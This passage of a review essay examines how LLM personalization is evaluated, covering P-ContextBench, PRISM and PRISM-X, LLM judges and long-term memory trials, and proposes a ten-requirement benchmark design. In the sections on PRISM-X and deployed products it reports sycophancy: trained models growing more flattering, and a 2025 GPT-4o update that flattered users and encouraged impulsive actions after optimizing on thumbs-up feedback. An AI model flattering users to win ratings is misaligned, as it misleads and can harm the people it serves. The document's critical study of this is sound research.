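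1. The pipeline picks a short demographic profile and expands it through an interview of more than 100 questions, with a language model supplying the answers. It extracts about 100 hidden facts from them. The one needed here, labelled HF-004, concerns the pill.
2. GPT-5.5 writes messages and calendar entries that imply the fact without stating it. For a medical fact, these might include a pharmacy pickup or a recurring appointment.
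3. GPT-5.4 sees only those fragments and tries to recover the fact. If it fails, or if a fragment gives the fact away too openly, the pipeline generates new fragments.
4. The pipeline mixes the fragments with everyday messages and errands, using 2.5 tokens of filler for every token of evidence.
5. GPT-5.5 writes the question and its key. Here the assistant should not support skipping the pill.
6. The tested model receives the full logs and the question, and has to cite evidence for its answer.
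7. A judge model checks whether the answer recognized the constraint, chose the right action and cited suitable evidence. It takes off marks for mistakes such as blind compliance or needless refusal. The result is a score from 0 to 15, which the program divides by 15.

In the paper's example, the tested model advises against skipping the pill, suggests asking Dr. Patel and identifies HF-004 as the relevant fact. A cautious assistant that knew nothing about the user would probably also advise against skipping medication. The evidence requirement is essential because a generic answer to this question could otherwise get full marks.

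The table shows results for the strongest of the five models tested and for one of the cheaper ones. Each model answered every question three times.

| Task | Questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6, average score | Full marks all three times | GPT-5.4-mini, average score | Full marks all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a fact in one app | 662 | 94.8% | 84.9% | 79.0% | 50.9% |
| Combine evidence from both apps | 662 | 86.0% | 59.1% | 66.2% | 22.2% |
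| Track a change over time | 663 | 72.9% | 30.8% | 49.1% | 2.6% |
| Infer a pattern, such as a motive | 1,360 | 74.5% | 32.4% | 54.8% | 3.4% |
| Respond to a request | 1,463 | 64.2% | 4.8% | 46.1% | 0.9% |

Part of the gap between the two measures comes from partial credit, which the average includes and the stricter measure doesn't. Brown and colleagues interpret the gap as unreliability, with models solving a question once and failing it the next time, but that can't be the whole explanation. If Claude Sonnet's answers to requests had always been either fully right or fully wrong, an average of 64.2% would mean full marks on all three attempts for at least 0.642³, or about 26%, of the questions, even if the attempts were independent. The actual figure was 4.8%, so many answers must have been partly right. The paper's error analysis supports this for changes over time, where 81% of the imperfect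 answers left out a required fact about the current situation.

Increasing the filler from 1 to 2.5 tokens per token of evidence lowered scores on the three harder tasks by only 0.7 points, a drop that could be chance, so finding the evidence was not the main obstacle.

### Whether P-ContextBench is the nearest thing to GSM8K

P-ContextBench has many of the properties that make GSM8K useful. Each question has a recorded key, the data and code are public, and the score doesn't depend on the reward model from training. It has several times as many questions as GSM8K's test set, and the strongest model tested scored far below perfect. If the questions leak, researchers can generate new people and new questions. Scoring by a language model is less dependable than comparing two numbers, but human annotators agreed with the model in over 95% of 300 sampled cases.

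A test without real users doesn't show whether anyone likes a model's responses, but it can still be useful. GSM8K doesn't show this either, and developers can use it to check that preference training hasn't damaged a model's arithmetic. P-ContextBench could serve as the same kind of check on whether a model can recall, select and use facts about its user. Invented users are well suited to this because researchers can change one thing at a time, which would be hard with real users. For example, Guo and colleagues could move the same preference further from the question, and Zhang and colleagues could remove every irrelevant record.

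P-ContextBench is much less complete as a test of personalized alignment. About 70% of its questions ask for facts or inferences about the invented person, which makes them closer to reading comprehension than to serving a user. The rest mostly concern constraints, such as medical conditions or commitments, and the same answer key could apply to anyone who shares them. The benchmark doesn't test preferences for short answers, a blunt tone or technical detail. Personalized reward models such as LoRe learn preferences like these from a user's comparisons, which P-ContextBench doesn't supply. PersonalLLM fits those methods better, but its users' preferences are built from other reward models.

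P-ContextBench is therefore the nearest counterpart to GSM8K for the use of known facts, but not for taste. Even for known facts, the comparison is weakest where the model has to decide how to treat the user, because a GSM8K problem has the same answer no matter who asks. When a user with diabetes asks to buy chocolate, Brown and colleagues want the assistant to warn, ask a question or suggest an alternative instead of simply complying. Under LUNAR's privacy criteria, such a warning could lose marks as a lecture based on the user's data. Some people with diabetes would be glad of the warning, while others might be buying a present and find it patronizing. The designers can write either reaction into the profile, but that won't tell them which one a real customer would have.

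## Judgments by people, by language models and from live use

To learn whether customers with diabetes want a warning about chocolate, researchers have to ask them. PRISM, one of the datasets on which Rezk and colleagues tested reward models, comes from a study in which people put their own questions to chatbots and rated the answers themselves.

### What PRISM recorded

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used a website for paid research participants to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. Each person filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted an AI model to behave. They then had up to six conversations with AI models: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about a subject that divides people in their community or country.

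A participant typed an opening message, saw responses from up to four of 21 models, and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The program stored each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which the participant did not see. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which offered two responses at every later turn. The study collected 68,371 ratings over 8,011 conversations, and each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it.

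PRISM is good evidence that people want different things. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared among the opening responses. Part of the variation comes from people asking about different subjects. But preferences still differed when Kirk and colleagues compared people who had typed nearly identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?"

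None of the 21 models was personalized, and the ratings apply only to what those models wrote in late 2023, not to a new policy's answers. The models were also told to stay within 50 words, so PRISM contains little information about who likes long answers. The sample leans toward white, Western and educated people.

### The same people, two years later

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) got around the main limitation by returning to the PRISM participants. In September 2025, 530 of them talked with four models side by side, without knowing which was which. The first was the original Llama 3.1 8B, and the second was trained with DPO on everyone's pooled PRISM choices. The third used a personalized form of DPO that represents each user as a mixture of shared components, much as LoRe does, and turns the mixture into ten artificial tokens placed before the prompt. The fourth was a Llama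 with 8 or 70 billion parameters that had no further training but was given a description of the user in its prompt.

The table shows how often participants preferred each model's first response. It also compares each model with the original on participants' ratings of the full conversations and the weekly price they said they would pay.

| Model | First response preferred | Rating, out of 100 | Weekly price |
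|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on individual choices | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on pooled choices | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Original | 22.0% | – | – |
| User described in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

This experiment compared individual with pooled training, which P-GenRM's evaluation did not do, and the users themselves were the judges. Pooled training produced three quarters of the improvement in ratings. Individual training added about 1.5 points out of 100, and when participants ranked the models after the full conversations, the difference between the two was small enough to be chance. Even the 1.5 points may not all come from personalization, because the two models had different training objectives. The experiment could have tested this by giving some participants a model tuned to somebody else, but it did not.

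Describing the user in the prompt lowered ratings when the profile contained only demographic facts. Responses based on those profiles had an average rating of 52. Adding a summary of the person's past choices raised the average to 59, about the same as the original model's. This doesn't necessarily contradict the success of in-context learning on Pref-LaMP, where the prompts contained examples of the author's own titles instead of a profile. Kirk and colleagues also caution that they used fairly small models and didn't optimize the prompts.

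Length explains much of the rest. The first responses averaged 262 characters for the prompted model, 306 for the original and 355 for the two trained ones. Each additional 100 characters raised the odds that a participant would prefer a response by 57%. At that rate, the prompted model's shorter responses would lower its odds by 18%, and the observed drop was 20%. The trained models' longer responses would raise their odds by about 25%, and the observed gains were 31% for pooled training and 46% for individual training. The individually trained model kept a significant advantage after the researchers adjusted for length.

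Training also made the responses more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend, according to scores from GPT-5.4. Participants gave higher ratings to responses with these traits. With length and the other traits held constant, one more point of flattery on a 10-point scale went with a rating 2.25 points higher. Specific, tailored content had about twice that effect. A user's own rating is the most direct evidence of what they like, but some of what people like in a single sitting may not be good for them over months.

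The two-year interval also gives some idea of how quickly personal preferences go out of date. 92% of participants agreed that their own 2023 description of how an AI model should behave still reflected their preferences. Agreeing with an old description is an easier test than choosing the same response twice, and 47% edited theirs when given the chance. But most edits were small, so general preferences of this kind seem to last.

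### A language model in the user's place

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether a language model could stand in for the participants. They gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and the four conversations the participant had just ranked. It picked the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' favourites by ranking matched their favourites by rating in 68.8% of cases. When GPT-4o played the participant and held the conversations itself, it did worse, at 32.3%.

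Across all the trials, the simulated rankings produced popularity estimates for the four models that correlated at 0.99 with the estimates from real participants. An LLM judge can therefore be right about the population and wrong about most individuals, because many of its individual errors cancel out. Despite the high correlation, GPT-4o mistakenly ranked pooled training above individual training when judging the participants' own conversations, an error that matters for personalization.

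The order of presentation also influenced GPT-4o. It ranked the first conversation in its prompt best 33.8% of the time and the last one 15.0%. When it held the conversations itself, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%. Real participants showed only a slight preference for the rightmost position. Shuffling the models prevents this bias from favouring one of them, but the bias still adds errors to individual judgments.

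### Three outsiders and 50 real users

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) used real conversations but had other people judge them. The 550 conversations, by 50 users, came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. They divided personalization into three stages: extracting facts about the user, deciding which facts matter for a new prompt, and writing a response that uses them.

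At the first stage, Llama 3.3 70B listed facts about each user, and three paid annotators checked them against the conversations. They found an additional 22% of the facts doubtful or wrong when the conversations were real instead of synthetic. The most common error was generalizing too far, such as concluding from one translation request that someone was learning French. Another was treating details of a task as facts about the user. When one user asked for a fictional cover letter, the model recorded that the user had five years of marketing experience. Benchmarks with invented users, such as PrefEval and PersonaLens, make this stage look easier than it is.

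Most of these errors seem fixable. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the annotators' labels and had Llama revise the facts that the classifier flagged. In a trial with 250 facts, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to above 90%.

For the second stage, annotators and five language models decided whether each of 3,969 facts should affect the response to a particular prompt. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

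> κ = (p − c)/(1 − c)

Here p is the share of cases on which two judges agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. The annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.43. The models agreed more among themselves, at 0.60, but their agreement with the annotators was only 0.30.

The main reason is that the models marked 40% to 60% of the facts as relevant, while each annotator marked about 20%. Suppose a model marks half of the facts, including every one that an annotator marked. The two still disagree on 30% of cases, so p is 0.7. Chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5, which gives a kappa of 0.4. A model that marks half of the facts can't score higher than this, so 0.30 is better than it looks. Training on the annotators' labels reduced the excess. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of marked facts that the annotators also considered relevant rose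 from 27% to 61%.

The agreement among annotators partly reflects how the researchers chose them. After a pilot with seven people, they removed two whose answers were far from the others', then kept three whose pairwise kappas were between 0.4 and 0.6. A random group would probably have agreed less.

At the third stage, the models wrote responses using only the facts that a majority of annotators had considered relevant. The annotators compared each personalized response with a generic one on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference. They judged the personalized response no better in 54.6% of cases, including ties, though the average rating of 3.18 slightly favoured personalization. Since people had selected the facts, poor selection can't explain the weak result.

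LLM judges gave higher ratings than the annotators did. Llama 3.3 70B, whose ratings correlated best with the annotators' average (0.376), gave an average rating of 4.02. (According to the paper's text, proprietary models had the best correlations, but in its table Llama comes first, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.362.) Several open models gave higher ratings to responses that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning", but this had little effect on the annotators' ratings.

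The annotators' ratings correlated at only 0.325 with one another, so the best LLM judge's correlation of 0.376 is better than it sounds. If r is the correlation between any two people, a fourth person's expected correlation with the average of three others is r/√((1 + 2r)/3), or about 0.44 here. The judge was therefore only a little worse than another human outsider would have been. Its inflated average score is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know whether personalization helps at all.

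None of the 50 users rated anything. They hadn't asked the questions either, because the prompts for the second and third stages came from a different dataset. The 54.6% therefore measures how often three outside annotators thought a response suited someone else's profile. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the user should ideally be the judge. Their result is more a reason for caution about automatic scores than a measurement of how satisfied users are.

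### Too little, too much or about right

A low correlation with human ratings doesn't show what a judge gets wrong. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests this using responses with known errors. Each of its 403 invented scenarios has a dialogue history, a new request and two responses, one that uses the history properly and one that contains a single deliberate error. The judge sees one response at a time and labels it "right", "under" (too little personalization) or "over" (too much).

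In one scenario, a user choosing a gym has said repeatedly that her daughter has a severe peanut allergy. She later asks whether the gym's nutrition station would suit her daughter, and the response recommends it without mentioning the allergy. The correct verdict is "under". In another, a user who refuses to see tribute bands asks about a restaurant for an anniversary, and the response compares the choice of restaurant to his or her rule about concerts. The correct verdict is "over". Some errors, such as following an outdated preference instead of its replacement, fit both descriptions, so either of these verdicts counts as correct.

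Two graduate students judged 100 of the scenarios under the same conditions as the models. The last column shows how often each judge found fault with a correct response.

| Judge | "Under" errors recognized | "Over" errors recognized | Errors of both kinds recognized | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of two people | 94.4% | 56.3% | 81.3% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 70.8% | 26.0% |
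| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 54.2% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 54.2% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 1.0% |

People were much better than the four models at noticing that a response had ignored something important. There were only 36 errors of this kind, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is too large to be due to chance for any of the models. The public version of the paper leaves out the individual scores of a fifth judge, Claude Opus 4.6, which may have scored higher than the best published result of 63.9%.

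The models also often got the direction of an error wrong. Over the full benchmark, they labeled 26.6% of "under" errors as "over". The rate was still about 20% after Liu and colleagues removed responses that might also have contained an "over" error. A developer who relied on such verdicts could respond to a forgotten allergy by making the assistant use less of what it knows about people.

Kimi K2.5 recognized more "over" errors than the two students did, but it also raised far more false alarms. The students may have missed these errors or seen nothing wrong with the responses. Some people would find the remark about tribute bands charming, for example. As with LUNAR, there is no real user who could say whether the responses were wrong.

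### Why written criteria make judging easy

Models judge much better when someone has written down what the user wants. On *Personalized RewardBench*, a model given the user's rubric almost always chose the right answer. PersEvalBench instead gives the judge the whole conversation. That should be enough, since students could work out most of the answers from it.

The judge's main difficulty is deciding whether an old preference applies to the new request and how much weight it deserves, rather than finding the relevant passage. When Liu and colleagues highlighted the passages that mattered, Kimi K2.5's recognition of errors rose only from 66.5% to 70.5%, and GLM-5's from 64.3% to 65.8%. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' second stage, models with a complete list of facts about a user still chose too many of them. A rubric for the particular question has already settled whether the preference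 applies and how much it counts, so the judge only has to check whether the response covers the listed items.

Judges' accuracy also depends on whether they compare responses or score them separately. *Personalized RewardBench* pairs each right response with a faulty one. When Liu and colleagues showed their judges both responses together and asked which used the history more appropriately, accuracy reached 89.0%. When the judges scored each response separately from 1 to 5, the right one scored higher in 63.0% of pairs, the two tied in 35.9%, and the faulty one scored higher in only about 1%. Separate scores therefore rarely favour the wrong response, but they are too coarse to register many of these errors. LUNAR, RealPref and PersonaLens all score responses separately, on scales of four or five points.

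LLM judges are fairly trustworthy for checking a response against criteria that are already correct. But a model that writes those criteria from a user's history must still decide what applies.

### Experiments lasting days and months

All these judgments concern single responses or conversations, but the benefits of memory should build up over time. Two recent experiments followed people for longer.

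*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day randomized trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people talked to a chatbot every day about their relationships. One group's chatbot had summaries of the previous days' conversations, another's had a profile of each user based on a long questionnaire, and the control group's had no information about its users.

Participants clearly noticed the personalization, but they didn't rate the personalized chatbots as more useful, competent or appropriate. The trial had about 330 people in each group and was designed to detect moderately small effects, so it could have missed a slight benefit. Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier trial in which giving an assistant access to past chats didn't make it more appealing, though it did make people more likely to see it as a friend.

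Ratings of usefulness rose by 0.14 points per session in all three groups. The control group shows that people rated the chatbot higher as they got used to it. A trial of only the chatbot with memory would have seemed to show that an assistant becomes more useful as it gets to know someone.

The number of personal details in participants' messages grew faster from day to day in the group with memory than in the control group. A company that counted such details as a sign of trust would have declared memory a success, even though the participants found the chatbot no more useful.

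The other experiment tested whether memory that scores better on benchmarks makes users more satisfied. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) had 40 people talk to an AI diary companion for four months. The program randomly gave each of the 1,872 sessions one of seven kinds of memory, from a summary of past conversations to the summary plus the full record. Accuracy on standard memory tests, which consist of direct questions about facts from earlier conversations, rose from 19.7% with the summary alone to 70.1% with the full record added, but users' satisfaction stayed the same.

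After exclusions, each kind of memory had about 180 rated sessions, so a real difference of up to roughly 0.2 standard deviations could have gone unnoticed. Because every version also had the summary, the experiment can't show that memory as a whole is useless. It found only that a gain of 50 points on the offline test made no detectable difference to users.

Recommender systems offer a precedent for testing in live use. An offline test checks how well a new recommender predicts clicks in old records, but people could only click on what the old system showed them. Companies also run live experiments because the offline test can't measure how people would react to recommendations they never saw. The diary companion's offline test was instead misleading because users seldom asked the companion to recall a fact.

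Sumida and colleagues found a clear reference to an earlier conversation in only about one of every 73 user messages. When there was one, the model often failed to use the information it had. One user said they planned to relax with the music the model had recommended, and the model replied that this sounded like a perfect way to unwind. When asked directly, the same model with the same record could name the musicians.

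Over 72 such moments, the model with the full record answered 78.8% of direct questions correctly but mentioned only 7.9% of the same facts in its replies. The 7.9% figure overstates the problem, since a natural reply wouldn't list every musician. By a more lenient standard, 22.2% of the replies showed some memory of the subject. GPT-5.5 did considerably better by that standard, but giving it more of the record didn't help either. The result is a reason to be cautious about the parts of P-ContextBench that ask directly for a fact about the user.

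Among 48 sessions in which users referred back to something, satisfaction scores were about half a standard deviation higher when the companion picked up the reference. Scores were about half a standard deviation lower than usual when it brought up the past at a bad moment, though there were only eight such sessions. Neither comparison was randomized, but they suggest that memory affects satisfaction in the rare sessions that involve it, and that averaging over all sessions hides this effect.

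### Signals from deployed products

Companies have published very little about whether memory or personalization improves the assistants they sell, and there seems to be no public randomized comparison of a major assistant with and without these features. The available evidence is about changes made for all users at once.

The most detailed account is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company improved the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested eight new versions on randomly chosen users for seven days each. Seven of the versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8% on a measure of breadth and 19.4% on a measure of depth. The tests show that a company can compare models on live users at a large scale. But they compared one general model with another, and more engagement doesn't necessarily mean that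 people got what they wanted.

Meta also tried to learn from individual reactions, such as a thumbs-up or whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering, so they relied mainly on trained annotators' preferences and used the reactions as a supplement. PRISM-X shows that behaviour can differ greatly from stated preference. The model a participant addressed first or wrote to most matched their stated preference in only about 30% to 39% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance.

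OpenAI's experience in 2025 shows what can happen when such signals guide training. The company released an update to GPT-4o on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In a passage of that statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions as a reward and included changes to memory, and that each change had looked beneficial by itself.

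Offline tests and the live A/B test both missed the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, says that some testers felt the model was slightly off, but users in the A/B test liked it, which persuaded OpenAI to go ahead. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

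Long-term measures have their own confounds when the product remembers its users. People who switch memory on are probably heavier users already, so comparing them with everyone else would overstate the feature's benefit. Random assignment removes that bias, but someone who has spent a year telling an assistant about their work and family may stay because they would have to start again with a competitor, even if the assistant's answers are no better. Higher retention would then show that memory makes an assistant harder to leave, which is valuable to the company but is weak evidence that the responses suit the user.

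## What a behavioural benchmark would need to provide

Retention, ratings and offline scores can all rise even when a policy's responses suit its users no better. Test designers treat this as a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score is good evidence about the thing it should measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Missing validity evidence is a bigger problem for a personalization benchmark than for an arithmetic test, because it is much less obvious what a personalization score measures.

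### Ten requirements

The flaws in existing tests suggest ten requirements for a better one. Designers can check that a benchmark meets each requirement before anyone relies on its scores.

1. The user concerned writes the target or judges the responses. Outsiders may reward personalization for its own sake. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, users with a clear preference chose the response written with stored facts 45% of the time, while an LLM judge picked it 67% of the time and a reward model 81%. Any stand-in should predict the user's recorded choices better than a rule that always gives the more common verdict. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), a study of personalized research reports, none of four LLM judges managed this.
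2. The scorer is independent of the reward model that steers the policy. On Pref-LaMP, one reward model preferred the titles it had steered every time. Designers can check independence by over-optimizing a policy on purpose, for instance by keeping the best of several hundred responses, and confirming that the benchmark score drops when users' own ratings do.
3. Every result includes a generic baseline, which is the same model trained just as carefully without information about individual users. In PRISM-X, training on pooled choices produced three quarters of the improvement in ratings, and without that baseline all of it would have looked like personalization. The baseline is strong enough if no other non-personal version of the model clearly beats it.
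4. A policy given another user's data scores lower. This swap control guards against policies that gain from extra text in the prompt, whoever it describes. The control needs a trial on a policy that can't read the user's data, where swapping should change nothing, and on one that follows a plainly stated preference, where it should lower the score.
5. The benchmark reports a noise ceiling. Without one, nobody can tell whether 70% is a poor score or close to perfect. Users have to repeat some of their own judgments a few weeks later. If they repeat about 70% of their choices, it takes roughly 900 repeats to measure the ceiling to within 3 points.
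6. General quality, over-personalization and privacy each get their own score. In a single total, better writing could hide a breach of privacy. Designers can test the separation with responses that contain one planted error, as Liu and colleagues did in PersEvalBench. The error should lower the score it belongs to and leave the others about the same.
7. The test requests come later than the history and from users the method did not train on. Otherwise a policy can succeed by recognizing a user or copying an old answer. Designers should search the histories for near-copies of the test items and compare scores for familiar and new users.
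8. There are enough users to tell two methods apart, since a small sample can rank methods by luck. Designers should calculate the number they need before collecting data and publish confidence intervals afterwards.
9. The scores predict what people choose in live use. In the MemUse study, 50 more points on an offline memory test made no detectable difference to satisfaction. To check this, researchers can assign users at random to policies with different benchmark scores and see whether they prefer the higher-scoring ones. If the true correlation is 0.7, about 14 policies give an 80% chance of detecting it.
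10. New questions regularly replace old ones, because questions leak and developers learn to do well on a fixed test. Running the same policies on old and new questions helps to expose leaks, since a policy that has seen the old ones should drop more than the rest. Akhtar and colleagues also advise designers to set the rules for revising or retiring a test when they create it.

### Why the swap control needs a baseline

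Testing personalization by giving a policy the wrong user's history can mislead badly, because another user's history differs in subject as well as in taste. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) show this in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*. They used an early LaMP task in which a model assigns a news article to one of 15 categories, with six articles from the user's history as context. After training a model on users' own histories, they changed only the history it received at test time. They also trained a separate model without any history.

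| History the model received | Accuracy | Advantage of the user's own history |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | – |
| Other users' articles, matched in category and text | 78.4% | 0.9 points |
| None, in training or testing | 77.1% | 2.3 points |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 points |
| None, removed only for testing | 74.5% | 4.8 points |
| A random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 points |

Giving the model the user's own history improved its performance by 2.3 points over a model that had never seen a history. Comparing it only with a random user's history would show a 10-point effect, but most of that is harm from misleading information, since the random history left the model almost 8 points below the one that had never seen a history. Removing the history only at test time doubles the apparent gain, because a model trained with histories has learned to depend on them.

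Much of what the model used was the subjects each user wrote about. When Romanova and colleagues replaced the articles with their category labels, the gap between a user's own history and a random one was still 86% as large. A person's usual subjects are useful information, but they aren't the same as taste. For users the model had not trained on, the advantage of a user's own history over a similar user's was only 0.65 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 2.2.

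*PRIME* (2025) had earlier replaced users' profiles with those of other users, including very similar ones, and found that every measure fell. It took this as confirmation that its method captures individual users. Given Romanova and colleagues' results, such a drop is not enough by itself to show this. *Less Is Personal* uses a better rule when it trains a system to select records from a user's history. A record earns credit for being specific to the user only if the selected history as a whole gives better results than no history.

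On the LaMP tasks, the same paper also found that swapping users' records made little difference. Setting quality with the user's own records at 100, it measured 99.1 with matched records from other people and 98.0 after swapping the whole history. Romanova and colleagues tested the paper titles that Rezk and colleagues used to build Pref-LaMP, and measured a ROUGE-1 of 50.08 with the author's own history and 50.06 with a random author's. Their model compresses each history into eight vectors and may lose whatever is distinctive about an author, so this doesn't prove that the titles contain nothing personal. But before a benchmark is used to rank methods, results from at least one method should show that its data contain something personal.

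A swap also fails to reveal personalization if the other user shares the first user's tastes as well as their subjects, because even an excellent personalized policy would perform just as well after the swap. The two users should therefore share only their subjects.

The same control, a scrambled profile, can test whether a judge uses information about the user. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 1,000 requests from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant with a coarse profile of the user, covering features such as age group, region and education. Its trained judge preferred responses written without the profile in 62.5% of comparisons when it couldn't see the profile, and in 54.8% when it could. When the judge saw a scrambled profile, this 7.7-point drop was 57% smaller. So a little over half of the drop came from matching the right user, and the rest from having any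 profile to read.

### Reading a score against the ceiling

Researchers sometimes divide a simulation's score by how consistently people repeat their own answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) quotes two such figures, 86% for Park and colleagues' simulated survey answers and 87.7% for those in *Twin-2K-500*. These figures sound impressive partly because the scale starts at zero, when always guessing the most common answer on Park and colleagues' survey would already score 75% on it.

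A fairer scale starts at the generic baseline:

> (P − B)/(C − B)

where P is the personalized score, B the baseline and C the ceiling. The result is 0 for a method that adds nothing to the baseline and 1 for a perfect one.

The choice of target also affects the noise. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that two runs of a benchmark can't agree perfectly on how models compare when a request has several legitimate answers and the score requires an exact match with one of them, chosen at random. Most requests to a chatbot have several legitimate answers, so a list of what the user wants is a better target than a single reference text.

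### Faults that a quality score would miss

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) measures three faults separately. The first is bringing up personal facts where they are irrelevant. The second is narrowing, in which a policy keeps offering what fits the user's profile and leaves out other good options. To measure narrowing, the researchers pool the answers written for many personas, about 20 per question, as a record of what a response could have included. The third is sycophancy, tested partly with Reddit posts by people who are clearly in the wrong.

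A benchmark would need to score privacy separately because a response can be accurate and relevant to the user but still unwelcome. In an example from *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a hotel recommendation mentions the user's earlier interest in facial surgery. The information is accurate and came from the user, but it doesn't belong in a hotel recommendation.

A benchmark also has to measure general quality separately from personalization when users are the judges. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the two strongest predictors of people's choices were extra headings and greater length, ahead of the relevance of the stored facts. Users could therefore prefer a policy for its better formatting even if it had learned nothing about them.

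### One design, from recruitment to score

The design below tries to meet all ten requirements. The numbers of weeks and requests are illustrative.

1. Researchers recruit 280 adults and expect to finish with about 200. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 16% of its judgments for problems such as failed attention checks, and a study lasting weeks will also lose participants.
2. For three weeks, participants take their own everyday requests to a plain assistant and choose between two responses on 30 of them. The requests, responses and choices become the user's history, from which participants can delete anything they like.
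3. Over the next two weeks, each participant brings 20 new requests. Before seeing any answer, they write down what a good one should cover, how long and how technical it should be, and which facts about them it should leave alone. These criteria are the answer key.
4. Participants rate four unlabelled responses to each request from 0 to 100. One is generic, one uses their history, one uses an invented person's history, and one forces in as many personal facts as possible. The invented history spares them from reading a stranger's private details. Three weeks later, they again choose their favourite response to five of the requests, which gives about 1,000 repeats for the noise ceiling.
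5. The researchers give an LLM judge each user's criteria and adjust its instructions using half of the participants. On the other half, it should pick the user's favourite about as often as users repeat their own choice. They keep the judge's identity secret so that nobody can train a policy against it.
6. A team submits a method and its generic baseline to a secure server. The server runs the method on every test request twice, once with the user's own history and once with the history of another participant who asks about similar subjects. It runs the baseline once. The judge scores all three responses against the criteria of the user who made the request.

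Let sᵤⱼ(h) be the score for user u's request j when the policy has history h. The user's own history is hᵤ, the other participant's is hᵥ, and bᵤⱼ is the baseline's score. With N users and M requests from each, the gain over the generic baseline is

> G = (1/N) Σᵤ (1/M) Σⱼ [sᵤⱼ(hᵤ) − bᵤⱼ]

and the gain over the swapped user is

> W = (1/N) Σᵤ (1/M) Σⱼ [sᵤⱼ(hᵤ) − sᵤⱼ(hᵥ)]

Suppose a method averages 74 with the right history and 66 with the wrong one, while its baseline averages 70. Then G, the gain over the baseline, is 4, and W, the gap between the right and wrong histories, is 8. If a second method averages 69 and 55 against the same baseline, its W is 14 but its G is −1. Its results clearly depend on the history, but its users would be better off with the generic model. A method should count as personalized only if the confidence intervals for G and W both lie above zero. The final report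 gives G first, then W and the separate scores for general quality, over-personalization and privacy.

*Personalized RewardBench* found that LLM judges can apply written criteria well, but users may forget to mention something they care about. The judge may also need training. Hong and colleagues tested judges on pairs for which real users had shown a preference. General models prompted as judges were right 55% to 65% of the time without a profile. A judge trained on users' preferences was right 77% of the time without a profile and 82% with one, about the same as human annotators.

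Once a year, a new group of participants would use about 14 of the submitted policies in ordinary conversations, without knowing which is which, and say which they would rather keep. If their preferences didn't rank the policies in the same order as G, the criteria or the judge would need to change. The new group's requests would also replace the oldest ones in the test.

### How many users it takes

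Each user tests both methods in a comparison, so the analysis needs only one number per user, the difference between the methods' average scores for that person. Suppose the true average difference is δ and the differences have a standard deviation of σ. The number of users required is

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a difference of 3 points and a standard deviation of 15 points, n = 7.84 × 225/9 = 196 users. Detecting a difference of 1.5 points would require four times as many users, or 784.

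The standard deviation of 15 is an assumption, since nobody has run this benchmark. Romanova and colleagues' study of 323 users provides a rough check. In that study, the effect of swapping in a random history had a standard deviation of 32 points for one model and 35 for another. With standard deviations that large, detecting a 3-point difference would take about 900 to 1,100 users.

Most of that spread was noise, because each user supplied only about five right-or-wrong items. When the researchers pooled all users' items and redrew them, which removed any real differences between users, the standard deviations were still 29 and 32 points. Subtracting the variances leaves standard deviations of about 13 and 15 points for the real differences. With 20 items per user, the total standard deviation would be 20 to 22 points, and the benchmark would need roughly 350 to 420 users.

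Scores from 0 to 100 should be less noisy than right-or-wrong items, and the gap between two good methods may vary less across users than the gap between a right and a wrong history. So a standard deviation of 15 is plausible but probably optimistic. A pilot with 50 people would measure the standard deviation to within about 20%, and the designers could then adjust the recruitment target. More requests per person would reduce the number of people needed, but if users really differ by 13 to 15 points, the benchmark would still need 160 to 200 people even with unlimited requests from each.

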